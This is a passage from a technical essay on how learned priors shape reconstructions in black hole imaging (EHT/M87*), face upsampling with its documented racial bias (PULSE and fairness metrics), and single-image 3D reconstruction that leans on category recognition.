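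The atmosphere and the equipment delay the signal and change its strength by unknown amounts at each site. Adding the phases (the positions of the stripes) around a triangle of sites cancels the delays, because each site's delay enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This sum is the closure phase. A ratio of strengths from four sites similarly cancels the errors in strength. Five sites form ten pairs, which give 20 numbers at a time but only 11 independent closure quantities.

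The imaging paper also gives an upper limit on the number of independent values an image can contain. The limit is the ratio of the field of view to the finest stripe spacing, squared. For a field of 128 microarcseconds and a spacing of 25 microarcseconds, it is about 26 values, in an image of 4,096 pixels.

### How the 2019 team tested its own assumptions

The collaboration split its imaging work among four teams, which worked for seven weeks without discussing their results. Two teams used hand-written priors, and two mainly used CLEAN, an older method that builds an image from points of light. All four found a ring about 40 microarcseconds across that was brighter in the south. The ring's thickness and how its brightness varied around the circle differed substantially between teams.

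The collaboration then ran three imaging programs with thousands of combinations of settings, on the real data and on simulated observations of four shapes: a ring, a crescent, a disc and a pair of blobs. It kept a combination only if the resulting images fitted the real data from every observing day and reproduced the simulated shapes well enough. In one program, 1,572 of 37,500 combinations passed.

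Settings chosen on rings might carry information about rings, just as a λ tuned on knee scans carries information about knees. To check this, the team repeated the selection, leaving out one shape at a time. When it left out the disc, all three programs still reconstructed a disc from the disc's data.

### Four learned priors and one set of measurements

In 2019 the software changed along with the assumptions. Feng, Bouman and Freeman (2024), in _Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87* under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors_, kept the method fixed and exchanged only the prior, a diffusion model trained on one of four image collections:

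- 45,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10)
- 160,000 photographs of celebrities' faces (CelebA)
- 100,000 images from general relativistic magnetohydrodynamic (GRMHD) simulations, which compute how hot, magnetised gas moves and shines near a black hole
- 9,070 images from a simpler model of the gas flow (RIAF), which produces plain crescents

They faded the edges of the photographs and faces to black, so all four priors assume a compact object on a dark background. For each prior and day they drew 128 images from an approximate posterior. The table gives average measurements for 6 April.

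| Feature | Photographs | Faces | GRMHD simulations | RIAF model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter, microarcseconds | 41.2 ± 5.3 | 41.7 ± 8.1 | 41.2 ± 2.2 | 42.6 ± 2.3 |
| Direction of the bright side (180° is south) | 170° ± 13° | 157° ± 18° | 150° ± 15° | 152° ± 17° |
| Brightness asymmetry | 0.28 ± 0.04 | 0.33 ± 0.07 | 0.24 ± 0.09 | 0.26 ± 0.03 |
| Width, microarcseconds | 12.4 ± 3.4 | 15.1 ± 6.6 | 9.1 ± 3.5 | 19.7 ± 4.2 |
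| Brightness of the centre relative to the ring | 0.07 ± 0.04 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.03 |

The ring appeared under every prior, including the two learned from images unrelated to black holes. Under the face prior, the ring seems to have been formed from an eye. The ring's diameter, asymmetry and bright-side direction agreed across priors within the uncertainties. Its width varied by a factor of two and the brightness of its centre by a factor of twelve, both in line with the training images. For example, GRMHD images have thin rings with wisps of gas, and so did the reconstructions made with the GRMHD prior.

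Nearly all the images fitted the measurements to within the noise, so the quality of the fit does not establish whether the ring is thin or thick. The face prior did worst on 10 April, the day with the fewest scans. It gave a diameter of 55.0 ± 15.8 microarcseconds, and the reconstruction had some face-like details.

The diameter hardly depends on the prior because the measurements determine it almost directly. For a thin ring, the measured strength first drops to zero when the distance between two telescopes, counted in wavelengths, satisfies

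diameter in radians ≈ 2.4 / (π × distance).

A zero in the visibility amplitude at 3.75 billion wavelengths corresponds to a thin ring 42 microarcseconds in diameter. The zero does not prove that the object is a ring, because the EHT team designed its simulated disc and pair of blobs to produce similar zeros. Other measurements are needed to distinguish the shapes. Measuring the ring's width requires baselines longer than about 5 billion wavelengths, where there are few data.

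### Which agreements count as evidence

The four priors agree, but they don't provide equally strong evidence. Feng and colleagues randomly resized the GRMHD training images so that their rings were between 35 and 48 microarcseconds across. A prior trained on these images was always likely to return a ring of about the right size.

Given measurements of a simulated pair of blobs, the photograph prior reached a correlation of 0.94 with the true image and the GRMHD prior only 0.49. For a simulated disc, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.59. The GRMHD prior's wrong images still fitted the closure phases as well as the photograph prior's better ones. The ring in the GRMHD reconstruction of M87* is therefore weak evidence for a ring. The photograph prior's ring is much stronger evidence, because that prior can also reproduce discs and blobs.

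The photographs contain many vertical and horizontal lines, from animals' legs, cars and horizons, and a simulated crescent reconstructed with the prior trained on them came out slightly square. Two replacement priors removed this distortion, one trained on warped versions of the photographs and the other on random patterns with no preferred direction.

Agreement within error bars also depends on how reliable the error bars are. Those for diameter and width in the table are averages of the uncertainty that the measuring software assigned to each image, so they do not simply show how much the 128 images differ. In a separate test on simulated black hole data, *MIRA* (2026) found that none of several methods for drawing images with a diffusion prior captured the posterior reliably. Feng and colleagues used a different method, which they chose for its accuracy, but the result is still a reason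 to interpret small differences in uncertainty cautiously.

### PRIMO and the thinner ring

Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I*, used simulations more directly. They took 30,720 GRMHD images, blurred them slightly, and calculated the patterns that best describe how the images vary. The leading pattern resembles the average image, and adding the next one makes the ring thicker or thinner. Twenty patterns account for 99% of the variation. PRIMO writes the image as

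image = a₁ × pattern 1 + a₂ × pattern 2 + … + a₂₀ × pattern 20

and searches for the weights a, together with a size and an orientation, that fit the telescope data.

This resembles the Gaussian prior of the two-pixel example, extended to a whole image. The telescopes record coarse stripes but miss most of the fine ones. PRIMO fills in the fine stripes based on how they correlate with coarse stripes in the simulations. It can only produce images that are sums of the 20 patterns, even if the data strongly support a different image.

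In *The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO*, Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the 2017 data. The reconstructed ring is 41.5 ± 0.6 microarcseconds in diameter and 9.6 ± 0.5 wide. Its width is about 0.23 of its diameter, whereas the 2019 analysis only limited the ratio to at most about 0.5. In Feng and colleagues' reconstructions for 6 April, the ratio is 0.22 with the GRMHD prior, 0.30 with the prior learned from photographs and 0.46 with the RIAF prior. PRIMO and the GRMHD diffusion prior agree closely, but both were trained on the same kind of simulation, so their agreement adds little evidence that the ring is thin.

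### Is the argument circular?

One objection to PRIMO is that, because it was trained on simulated black holes, it will produce an image that resembles them and so seems to confirm the simulations. Medeiros and colleagues argue that using a narrower training set to sharpen the image is justified because general-purpose methods, which did not assume a ring, had already found one.

PRIMO also allowed the weights of the patterns to vary twice as much as in the training images, and it fitted the size of the ring to the data. It accurately reconstructed simulated black holes with a different spin and other settings outside the training set. On the real data, the measurements restricted the weights of the leading patterns much more than the prior did, though the weights of the finest patterns stayed close to the prior.

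The reply is convincing for the ring's existence and diameter, which do not depend on the simulations. It is less convincing for the width, because general-purpose methods had not shown that the ring was thin. The tests with other spins use the same physics, so they show how PRIMO performs on an unfamiliar simulation, but not how it would perform if all the simulations shared a mistake.

Some support for a thin ring comes from work that did not train on simulations. In _How narrow is the M87* ring? II_, Lockhart and Gralla (2022) fitted an adjustable geometric ring to the data and again found a width of at most 0.25 of the diameter. But in _How narrow is the M87* ring? I_, Lockhart and Gralla (2021) had found that a different approximation for the noise in the closure quantities gives somewhat thicker rings. The inferred width therefore depends on how the noise is treated as well as on the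 prior.

### Scoring the priors against the data

Instead of treating all priors alike, one can ask which of them made the actual measurements most probable in advance. This probability is the evidence. Wang and Bouman (2026), in *Sample-efficient evidence estimation of score based priors for model selection*, estimate it for diffusion priors from the relation

log evidence = average log-likelihood over the posterior − distance from prior to posterior.

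The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the prior must change to fit the data. Two priors can therefore fit the data equally well and still get different scores if one needs a much larger change.

For the M87* data of 6 April, the GRMHD prior scored best, followed by priors trained on general pictures of space, faces, and handwritten zeros. The RIAF prior came last, although it models black holes and its images also fitted the data. It allows so few shapes that a moderate departure from them lowers its score more than unrelated subject matter lowers the scores of the zeros and faces priors.

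Wang and Bouman also simulated observations of 100 GRMHD test images to see what log evidence to expect if the prior were right. The average was 251 with a standard deviation of 24, so the real data's score of 231 is well within the normal range. A simulated observation of a pigeon scored 75. However, a distorted GRMHD image scored 210, only 1.7 standard deviations below the average, so the test could miss a moderate error in the simulations.

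### A feature that depends on the prior but may be real

Keeping only what appears under every prior can also remove something real. Several reconstructions by Feng and colleagues show a faint patch of light southwest of the ring. Its brightness varies across the photograph, face and GRMHD priors, and it is absent under the RIAF prior, which cannot represent it. PRIMO also produced an extended feature in the south, but it changed with the number of patterns, and Medeiros and colleagues concluded that it was "not required by the data".

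In *When the Prior Is Wrong* (2026), Wang and Bouman examined the patch by widening the GRMHD prior to include compact spots of light. They added spots of varying strength to the simulated images, trained a diffusion model on the result, and calculated which strength the data supported. On 5 and 6 April, the real data supported more extra light than 62 of 64 simulated observations without an added spot. On 10 and 11 April, the real data supported more than 61 and 57 of the 64. The light appeared southwest of the ring on all four days and might come from material that the black hole's jet carries away.

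The same test with rings stretched into ellipses gave no clear answer. The array is so insensitive to this change that many simulated observations of round rings also seemed to support an ellipse. Even a clear result would show only that a widened prior fits the data better. Researchers cannot use the data to check what the prior adds in the null space, so they have to choose a physically plausible change beforehand.

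### Errors that all the priors share

*Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), a philosophical analysis, argues that the case for trusting the 2019 image rests on its stability across different ways of analysing the data. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023) discusses a standard criticism of such arguments, that models which differ in many ways can still share a faulty assumption. Varying the other assumptions does not reveal it. The four priors of Feng and colleagues all assume a compact, centred object within 128 microarcseconds, and the reconstructions all use the same telescopes and forward model.

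Miyoshi and colleagues maintain that this kind of error produced the ring. In *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2022), they argue that the gaps between the telescopes, together with a narrow field of view, would produce a ring of about 40 microarcseconds whatever the true object looked like. The EHT collaboration rejects this, replying that four independent analyses had recovered the ring and that it appears with various fields of view. Miyoshi's group quotes this reply in its answer, *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (2022). One of the four analyses, by Lockhart and Gralla, uses a model that starts from a ring, so it is not an independent test of the shape.

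The simulations are stronger evidence against the claim. They included the real array's gaps, and both the 2019 programs and the photograph prior still reconstructed discs as discs and pairs of blobs as pairs of blobs, so the gaps do not turn every object into a ring. The simulated objects were compact, though, so they are a weaker test of the field of view.

Repeating the observation on several days does not remove a shared error either. *Hierarchical Interferometric Bayesian Imaging* (2025), which uses a hand-written prior with adjustable settings, obtains similar average images for all four days, but the telescopes were in the same places each day and left similar gaps in the data. A telescope at a new site would be a better check because it would record stripes that each prior has so far had to fill in. Astronomers could then compare those readings with each reconstruction's predictions.

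## Enlarging low-resolution faces: how the make-up of a dataset shows in the output

A tiny photograph of a face determines much less than the radio telescope data for M87*, which fixed the ring's diameter under every prior. Shrinking a portrait from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 16 by 16 replaces each block of 64 by 64 pixels with roughly its average, leaving 256 values from which to recover 1,048,576 in each colour channel. Eyes, nose and hairline merge into a few squares. Skin tone is uncertain too, because a dark-skinned face in bright light and a light-skinned face in dim light can produce nearly the same averages. Software that enlarges such a picture has to take these details from a prior, and the mix of people in the training photographs affects which face comes out.

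### PULSE: a search through generated faces

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, wanted to avoid the blur that squared error causes when it averages all the faces that fit. They used StyleGAN, a generator that Nvidia researchers had trained on FFHQ, a collection of portraits from Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of 512 random numbers into a realistic face. PULSE starts from one such list, generates a face, shrinks it, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the mismatch

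‖shrink(G(z)) − y‖,

where z is the list, G the generator and y the given small picture. A hundred rounds take about five seconds. The search considers only lists of the length that random ones nearly always have (about √512), because other lists tend to give unrealistic faces. As with a plug-in denoiser, the forward model stays outside the network.

Forty people rated faces enlarged eightfold on a scale from 1 to 5. PULSE scored 3.60, close to the 3.74 of the real photographs, and the best competing method scored 2.92. But PULSE's PSNR, which measures how closely the pixels match the true photograph, was only 22.0 dB, compared with 23.4 dB for the blurry enlargements from ordinary interpolation and 25.9 dB for a network trained on squared error. Starting PULSE from different lists of numbers also produced visibly different people whose images all shrank to the same small picture.

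### The Obama picture and the argument over its cause

According to The Gradient, a programmer posted an easy-to-run version of PULSE on 19 June 2020, and the next day another user showed that it turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) describes similar results for the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Checking the output against the measurements would not have exposed the error, because PULSE searches for faces that agree with them.

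Menon and colleagues wrote on the project's page that PULSE produced white faces much more often than others, and that it had probably inherited this from StyleGAN's training data. They revised the paper and tested whether the search was the cause instead. Changing the length of the lists or trying many random starting points made no apparent difference. PULSE found a fitting face for 79% of Black faces, 83% of white faces and 87% to 90% of faces in five other groups, and these differences do not look like the main cause. The remaining explanation was the generator, since an earlier analysis had found that 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white and 10.1% Black.

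The artist Mario Klingemann blamed PULSE's search. He used a different search with the same StyleGAN and the same pixelated picture, and obtained more non-white faces. His result is hard to reconcile with the test of random starting points, unless his search reached faces that PULSE's restrictions exclude.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who studies fairness in AI, objected to reducing the harm to dataset bias. LeCun replied that he had not meant that data is the only cause in general, but maintained that it was the cause here. The researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi pointed to the training objective. He suggested that a network trained on the whole American population using average error would make almost everyone look white, and that using median error might make more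 people look Black.

Deborah Raji, an AI accountability researcher, told The Verge that the failure to test for the problem was "astounding". Menon and colleagues had evaluated PULSE on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits that they later described as almost 90% white. Because this test set had much the same imbalance as the training set, it was unlikely to reveal the problem.

### One training set, three kinds of answer

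Suppose 80% of the training faces belong to one group and 20% to another, and a low-resolution image fits faces from both equally well. The posterior is then also 80/20. Suppose also that some feature equals 1 in the majority and 0 in the minority, and that the test faces are also split 80/20, so the prior is exactly right.

| Method | Output for this picture | Majority shown correctly | Minority shown correctly | Mean squared error |
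|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer | Always the majority | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Random draw from the posterior | Minority 20% of the time | 80% | 20% | 0.32 |
| Conditional mean | A blend, 0.8 | Never | Never | 0.16 |

The most probable answer is right for 80% of people and the random draw for only 68%, but the most probable answer is wrong for every member of the minority. Better data from the same population would not help, because the data already describe that population perfectly. These errors come from the method's rule for choosing one answer. El Mhamdi was right that the objective matters, but median error makes things worse in this example, because the feature's median is 1, the majority's value.

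Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, work through a picture that favours the minority. If it is twice as likely to come from a minority face as from a majority face, the posterior probability of the minority is

(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 1/3.

The most probable answer is still the majority. It changes only when the evidence exceeds four to one.

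A shift in the population adds a second error. If the people who use the software are divided 50/50, the correct probability of the minority for the same picture is 2/3, which makes it the more probable answer. Sampling with the old prior shows the minority half as often as it should. The effect on mistakes is clearest for the picture that fits both groups equally. In the original population, 16% of all people are minority members shown as majority (0.2 × 0.8), and another 16% are majority members shown as minority (0.8 × 0.2). In the 50/50 population, these shares become 40% and 10%.

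### Cats and dogs with one generator

To compare the methods, Jalal and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, on photographs of cats and dogs in different proportions. They ran PULSE on it and also sampled from the posterior using Langevin dynamics. Langevin dynamics repeatedly moves the image towards higher posterior probability and adds random noise, so it explores the possible images instead of settling on one. The table shows the percentage of test animals reconstructed as the other species from 8-by-8-pixel images. The test sets had the same proportions of cats and dogs as the training sets.

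| Training and test animals | PULSE, cats wrong | PULSE, dogs wrong | Sampling, cats wrong | Sampling, dogs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats, 80% dogs | 81% | 2% | 56% | 12% |
| 50% cats, 50% dogs | 32% | 36% | 24% | 29% |
| 80% cats, 20% dogs | 0.2% | 98% | 14% | 75% |

PULSE returns whatever fitting image its search reaches, without calculating which species is more probable. Most random starting points probably lie nearer to the majority species. Starting at random therefore does not make the result a draw from the posterior. With 80% dogs, PULSE still made fewer mistakes in total than sampling, 111 against 129, so it would have scored higher on overall accuracy.

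When the small picture was a single pixel, it contained almost no information about the species. Sampling then turned 82% of the cats into dogs and 21% of the dogs into cats, close to the theoretical 80% and 20% in the example.

In another test, Jalal and colleagues took 200 images from the generator trained on 20% cats, shrank them and reconstructed them. The generator could produce the correct images, since it had made them. At 8 by 8 pixels, PULSE still turned 48 of 60 cats into dogs, while sampling did this to 11. The dataset determined which animal was more often reconstructed wrongly, and the method determined how often, so each side of the 2020 dispute had part of the explanation.

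The comparison on human faces is harder to interpret because PULSE and the sampler used different generators, but it does show what happens to a rare group when the prior suits the test images. After 32-fold shrinking, sampling reconstructed 282 of 301 adults without glasses as adults without glasses, but only 5 of 10 children with glasses as children with glasses. The second rate is uncertain because the group is so small, but a lower rate is expected for a rare group.

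### What would count as fair

Jalal and colleagues propose several definitions of fairness. Representation demographic parity requires that every group have the same chance of being shown as itself. Proportional representation requires that each group's share of the outputs match its share of the people. These two conflict whenever one group is a majority and the pictures are ambiguous. If a method shows a fraction α of each group correctly in the 80/20 population, the majority makes up 0.8α + 0.2(1 − α) of the outputs, which equals 0.8 only if α = 1, meaning the method makes no mistakes.

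Whether the rates are equal also depends on how the groups are defined. Suppose a method reconstructs 90% of South Asian faces as South Asian and 90% of East Asian faces as East Asian, and sometimes confuses the two. It then reconstructs more than 90% of Asian faces as Asian, so its rate for white faces cannot match both the 90% rate for each subgroup and the higher rate for Asians as a whole.

A stricter version, conditional proportional representation, requires that for each low-resolution image, the share of outputs showing each group match that group's posterior probability. Jalal and colleagues prove that posterior sampling is the only method that achieves this for every possible grouping, and it needs no group labels. For any two groups, it also reconstructs as many members of the first as the second as it does the reverse. Users can rerun the sampler until a face represents them, but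 this helps only those who already know what the face looks like.

When two groups have the same number of mistakes, the smaller group has a higher error rate, which Jalal and colleagues list as a limitation. For two groups, giving both equal weight in the prior equalises the error rates, but this requires labels and a prior that deliberately departs from the population. The definitions also ignore image quality, so a method could satisfy them while reconstructing every minority face badly. *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration* (2024) addresses this by comparing the distributions of real and restored images for each group.

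### Changing the faces in the training set

In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment LeCun had described, training two versions of each of five methods on different populations. They trained one version on FairFace, which has roughly equal numbers of faces from seven racial groups, and the other on UnfairFace, a subset of it that is more than 80% white, like common face datasets. They tested the methods on 200 faces from each group.

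The middle columns give the share of faces that a classifier assigned to a different race from the original after enlargement from 16 by 16 to 128 by 128 pixels. For the last two columns, the team averaged many faces and shrank the result to 4 by 4 pixels, which removes nearly all information about race. The imbalance score is 0 if the outputs are spread evenly over the seven groups and 6 if all belong to one. Pixel2Style2Pixel (pSp) computes StyleGAN's input directly from the small picture, and DDRM is a diffusion method. The two pSp versions always return the same output for a given input, so they have no imbalance score here.

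| Method | Wrong race, trained on UnfairFace | Wrong race, trained on FairFace | Imbalance, UnfairFace | Imbalance, FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% | 5.67 | 2.43 |
| pSp | 56% | 37% | – | – |
| pSp, adapted for fairness | 46% | 30% | – | – |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% | 2.85 | 0.24 |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% | 5.20 | 0.08 |

The training set hardly affected posterior sampling at 16 by 16 pixels, but strongly affected it at 4 by 4, where the output depends almost entirely on the prior. DDRM, which is also meant to sample from the posterior but takes only about 20 steps, was the most sensitive of the five methods to the training set. A method meant to sample from the posterior may therefore still rely too much on its prior.

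Training on balanced data did not remove the bias in PULSE's output. Given the uninformative pictures, PULSE stopped producing white faces and returned almost only faces that the classifier labelled Southeast Asian or Latino. Even after balanced training, none of the methods passed a statistical test for equal treatment.

Part of the difference between the columns may come from the amount of data, since UnfairFace had about 20,000 images and FairFace 87,000. The classifier is also only about 71% accurate on FairFace. Laszkiewicz and colleagues kept only test faces that it labelled correctly, but it could still mislabel the reconstructions.

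### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Addressing Racial Bias in AI-Driven Photo Restoration* tested common models on repairing 500 scratched and faded photographs. The models altered African facial features in 72% of cases, for example by lightening the skin. Fine-tuning on 5,000 historical images of African people reduced the rate to 18%.

Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, found a similar effect in compression, where one network stores a face in very few bits and another reconstructs it. All nine models they tested lightened African faces at low bit rates. PSNR and SSIM did not reveal the problem, because they were nearly the same for every racial group. The change was visible to human annotators, whose accuracy in naming the original skin type of African faces fell by 32%.

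Racially balanced training helped with one dataset and not with another. Even a model trained only on African faces made some of them lighter. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the second-darkest skin type was more common than the darkest in that training set, as it is in a comparable collection (58% against 39%). Balancing the races still leaves a majority skin type within each race, so the 80/20 argument applies there too. Training only on the darkest type improved the result. However, some of the measured bias came from the classifier, which also labelled dark skin as lighter in original photographs that had only been blurred.

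Other compression results are milder. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) found that compression widened the spread between skin tones, mostly because of the older JPEG 2000 format, but does not claim that the dataset shows a clear penalty for darker skin. The skin tones ranked in the same order under its own learned method as under the hand-designed formats.

Image models can change a person's skin tone even when the input contains that information. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026), Seo, Hong and colleagues gave three image editors complete portraits of 84 people, with instructions such as showing the person as a doctor. Of the 5,040 results, 72% to 75% of those from Indian and Black portraits had lighter skin, against 44% of those from white portraits. Two AI models scored the results, and human raters confirmed the racial difference but judged the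 lightening to be weaker. Adding a written description of the person's appearance to the instruction reduced unwanted changes of race in the one editor tested, most of all for Black portraits. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that most models carried out the requested edits about equally well across skin tones, but on one of its two datasets all models made the most unrequested changes to dark-skinned men.

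FFHQ is still in use. *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (2026) tests reconstruction on it and warns that the results may not hold for underrepresented groups.

Newer restoration methods handle the ambiguity in different ways. *A2BFR* (2026) lets the user describe the person's attributes in text, which adds information that the small picture lacks, provided that the description is true. *Bridging Information Asymmetry* (2026) instead aims for less variation between repeated restorations of one picture, and reports better preservation of identity. Low variation alone would not show that identity is preserved. A method that always returned the most probable answer would not vary at all, but in the 80/20 example it would show every member of the minority as someone from the majority.

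## 3D shapes from one photograph and pictures from brain scans: reconstruction by recognising the category

A pixelated portrait at least contains the rough layout of a face. A photograph of a chair doesn't show its far side, and a brain scan of someone looking at that photograph records it only indirectly, through changes in blood flow. In both tasks, a program can produce a convincing result without reconstructing much, by recognising that the picture shows a chair and returning a typical one. Two studies, one for each task, found that well-known methods relied heavily on this shortcut.

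### Three networks against two programs that only recognise

Each pixel of a photograph records the nearest surface along one line of sight. Whatever lies behind that surface could have any shape without changing the picture, so the hidden side has to come from a prior. Shading, outlines and perspective carry information about the shape of the visible side. A network that reconstructs the object has to use these clues, while one that only recognises it can ignore most of them.

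*What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?* (Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues, 2019) compared three leading networks of the time with two baselines that can only perform recognition. The networks were OGN, which fills a grid of small cubes (voxels); AtlasNet, which joins patches of surface; and Matryoshka Networks, which combine nested depth maps. All the methods learned from ShapeNet, a collection of computer-made 3D models in 55 classes such as chairs, aeroplanes and lamps. The team used 70% of the models in each class for training and 20% for testing, and rendered each model from five directions.

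The clustering baseline sorts the training shapes into 500 groups, computes the average shape of each group, and trains an image classifier to assign pictures to groups. Its answer is always one of the 500 averages. The retrieval baseline trains a network to turn a picture into a short numerical description of a shape. It then returns the training shape whose description is closest, so its output is always a shape from the training set.

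The score was the intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume that the predicted and true shapes share divided by the volume that at least one of them occupies. A perfect match scores 1. A cube shifted sideways by a quarter of its width scores 0.6, because the two positions share 0.75 of a cube's volume and together occupy 1.25.

Retrieval had the highest mean and median IoU and the best result in 30 of the 55 classes. Clustering also beat OGN and AtlasNet. For one picture of a motorcycle, the networks scored between 0.38 and 0.47, clustering 0.46 and retrieval 0.57. Tatarchenko and colleagues also compared the distributions of scores within each class, and for the vast majority of classes a statistical test could not distinguish the networks from the baselines. They concluded that the networks mainly recognise the object's category.

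That last inference is less well supported than the ranking. Failing to find a difference does not prove there is none, and two methods can have the same spread of scores while failing on different objects. Half of the retrieval baseline's answers also scored below 0.43, a range in which Tatarchenko and colleagues warn that IoU is a poor guide to whether two shapes look alike. The firmer result is that the benchmark did not require reconstruction, since a program incapable of it came first.

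### Why the benchmark rewarded recognition

One reason was that the test shapes resembled the training shapes. Tatarchenko and colleagues searched the training set for the shape that overlapped most with each test shape. This "oracle" can't be used in practice because it needs the right answer, but it shows how well perfect recognition would do. It beat every real method by a wide margin. For the motorcycle, the closest training shape scored 0.76.

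The other reason was that ShapeNet aligns all objects of a class, so every chair faces the same direction and has its legs in roughly the same part of the grid. Most networks learned to output shapes in this fixed orientation. Pictures of a chair from the front and from the side then have the same correct answer, and the network can find it by identifying the chair, without working out which way the chair faces relative to the camera.

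In a viewer-centred frame, the correct shape turns with the camera. When the team repeated the comparison in this frame, IoU fell slightly for OGN and Matryoshka Networks and more for retrieval. Retrieval also no longer clearly won on a stricter score, which combines the share of the predicted surface within a small distance of the true one and the share of the true surface within that distance of the prediction. On chairs, Matryoshka Networks scored 0.27, retrieval 0.20 and the oracle 0.23. The networks may therefore have been doing more than recognising, although the new frame also put retrieval at a disadvantage because it had to treat the five views of each object as five different shapes.

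Testing a network on classes missing from its training set is a more direct way to detect the shortcut. Bautista, Talbott and colleagues (2020), in *On the generalization of learning-based 3D reconstruction*, trained networks only on cars, chairs and aeroplanes and tested them on ten other classes. OccNet, an established network, often turned an unfamiliar object into something from the nearest training class, such as a mobile phone into a chair. Given one picture, OccNet had an IoU of 0.05 on telephones, against 0.75 when telephones were in the training set.

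The team also trained OccNet in a viewer-centred frame and built a new network, 3D43D. OccNet compresses the whole photograph into one list of numbers, which suits recognising the object. 3D43D keeps features for each part of the photograph and links each point in space to where it would appear in the photograph. The table gives the mean IoU on the ten unfamiliar classes.

| Network | One picture | Five pictures |
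|---|---|---|
| OccNet, shared orientation | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| OccNet, viewer-centred | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 3D43D, viewer-centred | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Four more pictures greatly reduce what a prior has to supply, yet OccNet gained almost nothing from them, while 3D43D improved a lot. Part of the difference comes from the design, since OccNet takes one picture and Bautista and colleagues had to average its features over the five. They also suggest that extra views of an unfamiliar object can reinforce the wrong class. 3D43D was still far from solving the problem. With one picture, its IoU on telephones was 0.27 without training on them, against 0.74 with it.

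### Whether newer 3D models still depend on recognition

The models that followed learned from far more shapes, and many are generative. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models copy their training data, as denoisers trained on few images do. They compared the distance from each generated shape to its nearest training shape with the same distance for real shapes held out of training. Early models trained on a single ShapeNet class produced near-exact replicas. Two later models produced clearly new chairs, and shapes from Trellis, which was trained on about 500,000 shapes, were only slightly closer to the training set than the held-out shapes were. The largest version of Trellis copied the most. Randomly rotating the training shapes reduced copying, which fits the idea that a shared orientation makes shapes easier to memorise.

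These tests started from text prompts or class names, so they show that the newer models can make new shapes but not that they base them on a photograph. *Cue3D* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing one visual clue at a time from the input of seven image-to-3D models. Replacing an object's surface texture with noise, an unrelated pattern or flat grey hardly changed the results of several models as long as the shading was intact, but removing the shading made the results worse. Turning the pictures into ink drawings or flat designs also reduced quality markedly, although the objects stayed recognisable. A program that only identified the object should have lost much less from that change, so these models use shading to work out shape.

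These models still depend on the object being of a familiar kind. Li and colleagues also tested all seven models on random assemblies of simple textured solids, which have detailed surfaces but do not form any recognisable kind of object. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and true surfaces, multiplied by 1,000, for three of the models.

| Model | Household objects, whole shape | Random assemblies, whole shape | Household objects, visible side | Random assemblies, visible side |
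|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trellis | 39.6 | 78.1 | 19.8 | 43.2 |
| Hunyuan3D-2 | 41.8 | 78.1 | 19.1 | 35.5 |
| OpenLRM | 80.9 | 96.6 | 33.0 | 45.2 |

The errors of the two best models roughly doubled on the assemblies, even on the side visible in the photograph. Trellis had half the error of OpenLRM on household objects but only a fifth less on the assemblies. Much of its lead therefore comes from its learned prior for what objects usually look like. Some of the increase in error may be because the assemblies are harder for any method. Separating the two causes would require testing a model trained on such assemblies, the equivalent of the comparison that Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues made in MRI.

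Recognition can also be a legitimate source of information. In *SAM 3D*, a Meta project, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025) point out that people use recognition too, and that a new object usually consists of parts they have seen before. They trained their model first on 2.7 million computer-made shapes, then on nearly a million real photographs for which annotators picked the best of several proposed shapes. In tests on real objects and scenes, people preferred its results to those of competing models by at least five to one.

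The group also published a benchmark of 1,000 photographs, each paired with a 3D shape made by a professional artist. The artists worked from the same single photographs, so the far side of each reference shape is an artist's guess. If the model's shape agrees with the reference on the far side, the model has a prior like the artists'. That is useful for a film or a game, but it does not show that the hidden side is right.

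According to *Pixal3D* (2026), generators trained directly on 3D shapes typically still place objects in a shared, fixed pose, so different points of an object can correspond to the same pixels. Its own model generates the shape in the camera's frame instead. *Coarse3D* (2026) compromises by keeping the object upright and centred but turning it to face the direction from which the first picture was taken. Generators can also alter the visible parts of an object. *CUPID* (2025) shows the generator Trellis changing the colours of a candle and a teddy bear, and aims to reproduce the visible parts faithfully while allowing variety in the hidden ones.

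*Infer3D* (Kiruga, Hamilton and Tenenbaum, 2026) takes a different approach, similar to PULSE's search through generated faces. It searches for the settings of a generative image model that best reproduce the photograph, and uses a second, frozen network to keep the result a consistent 3D object. On unfamiliar scenes it was more accurate than networks that compute the shape in one pass, even ones trained on more data. It uses extra computation only on ambiguous pictures.

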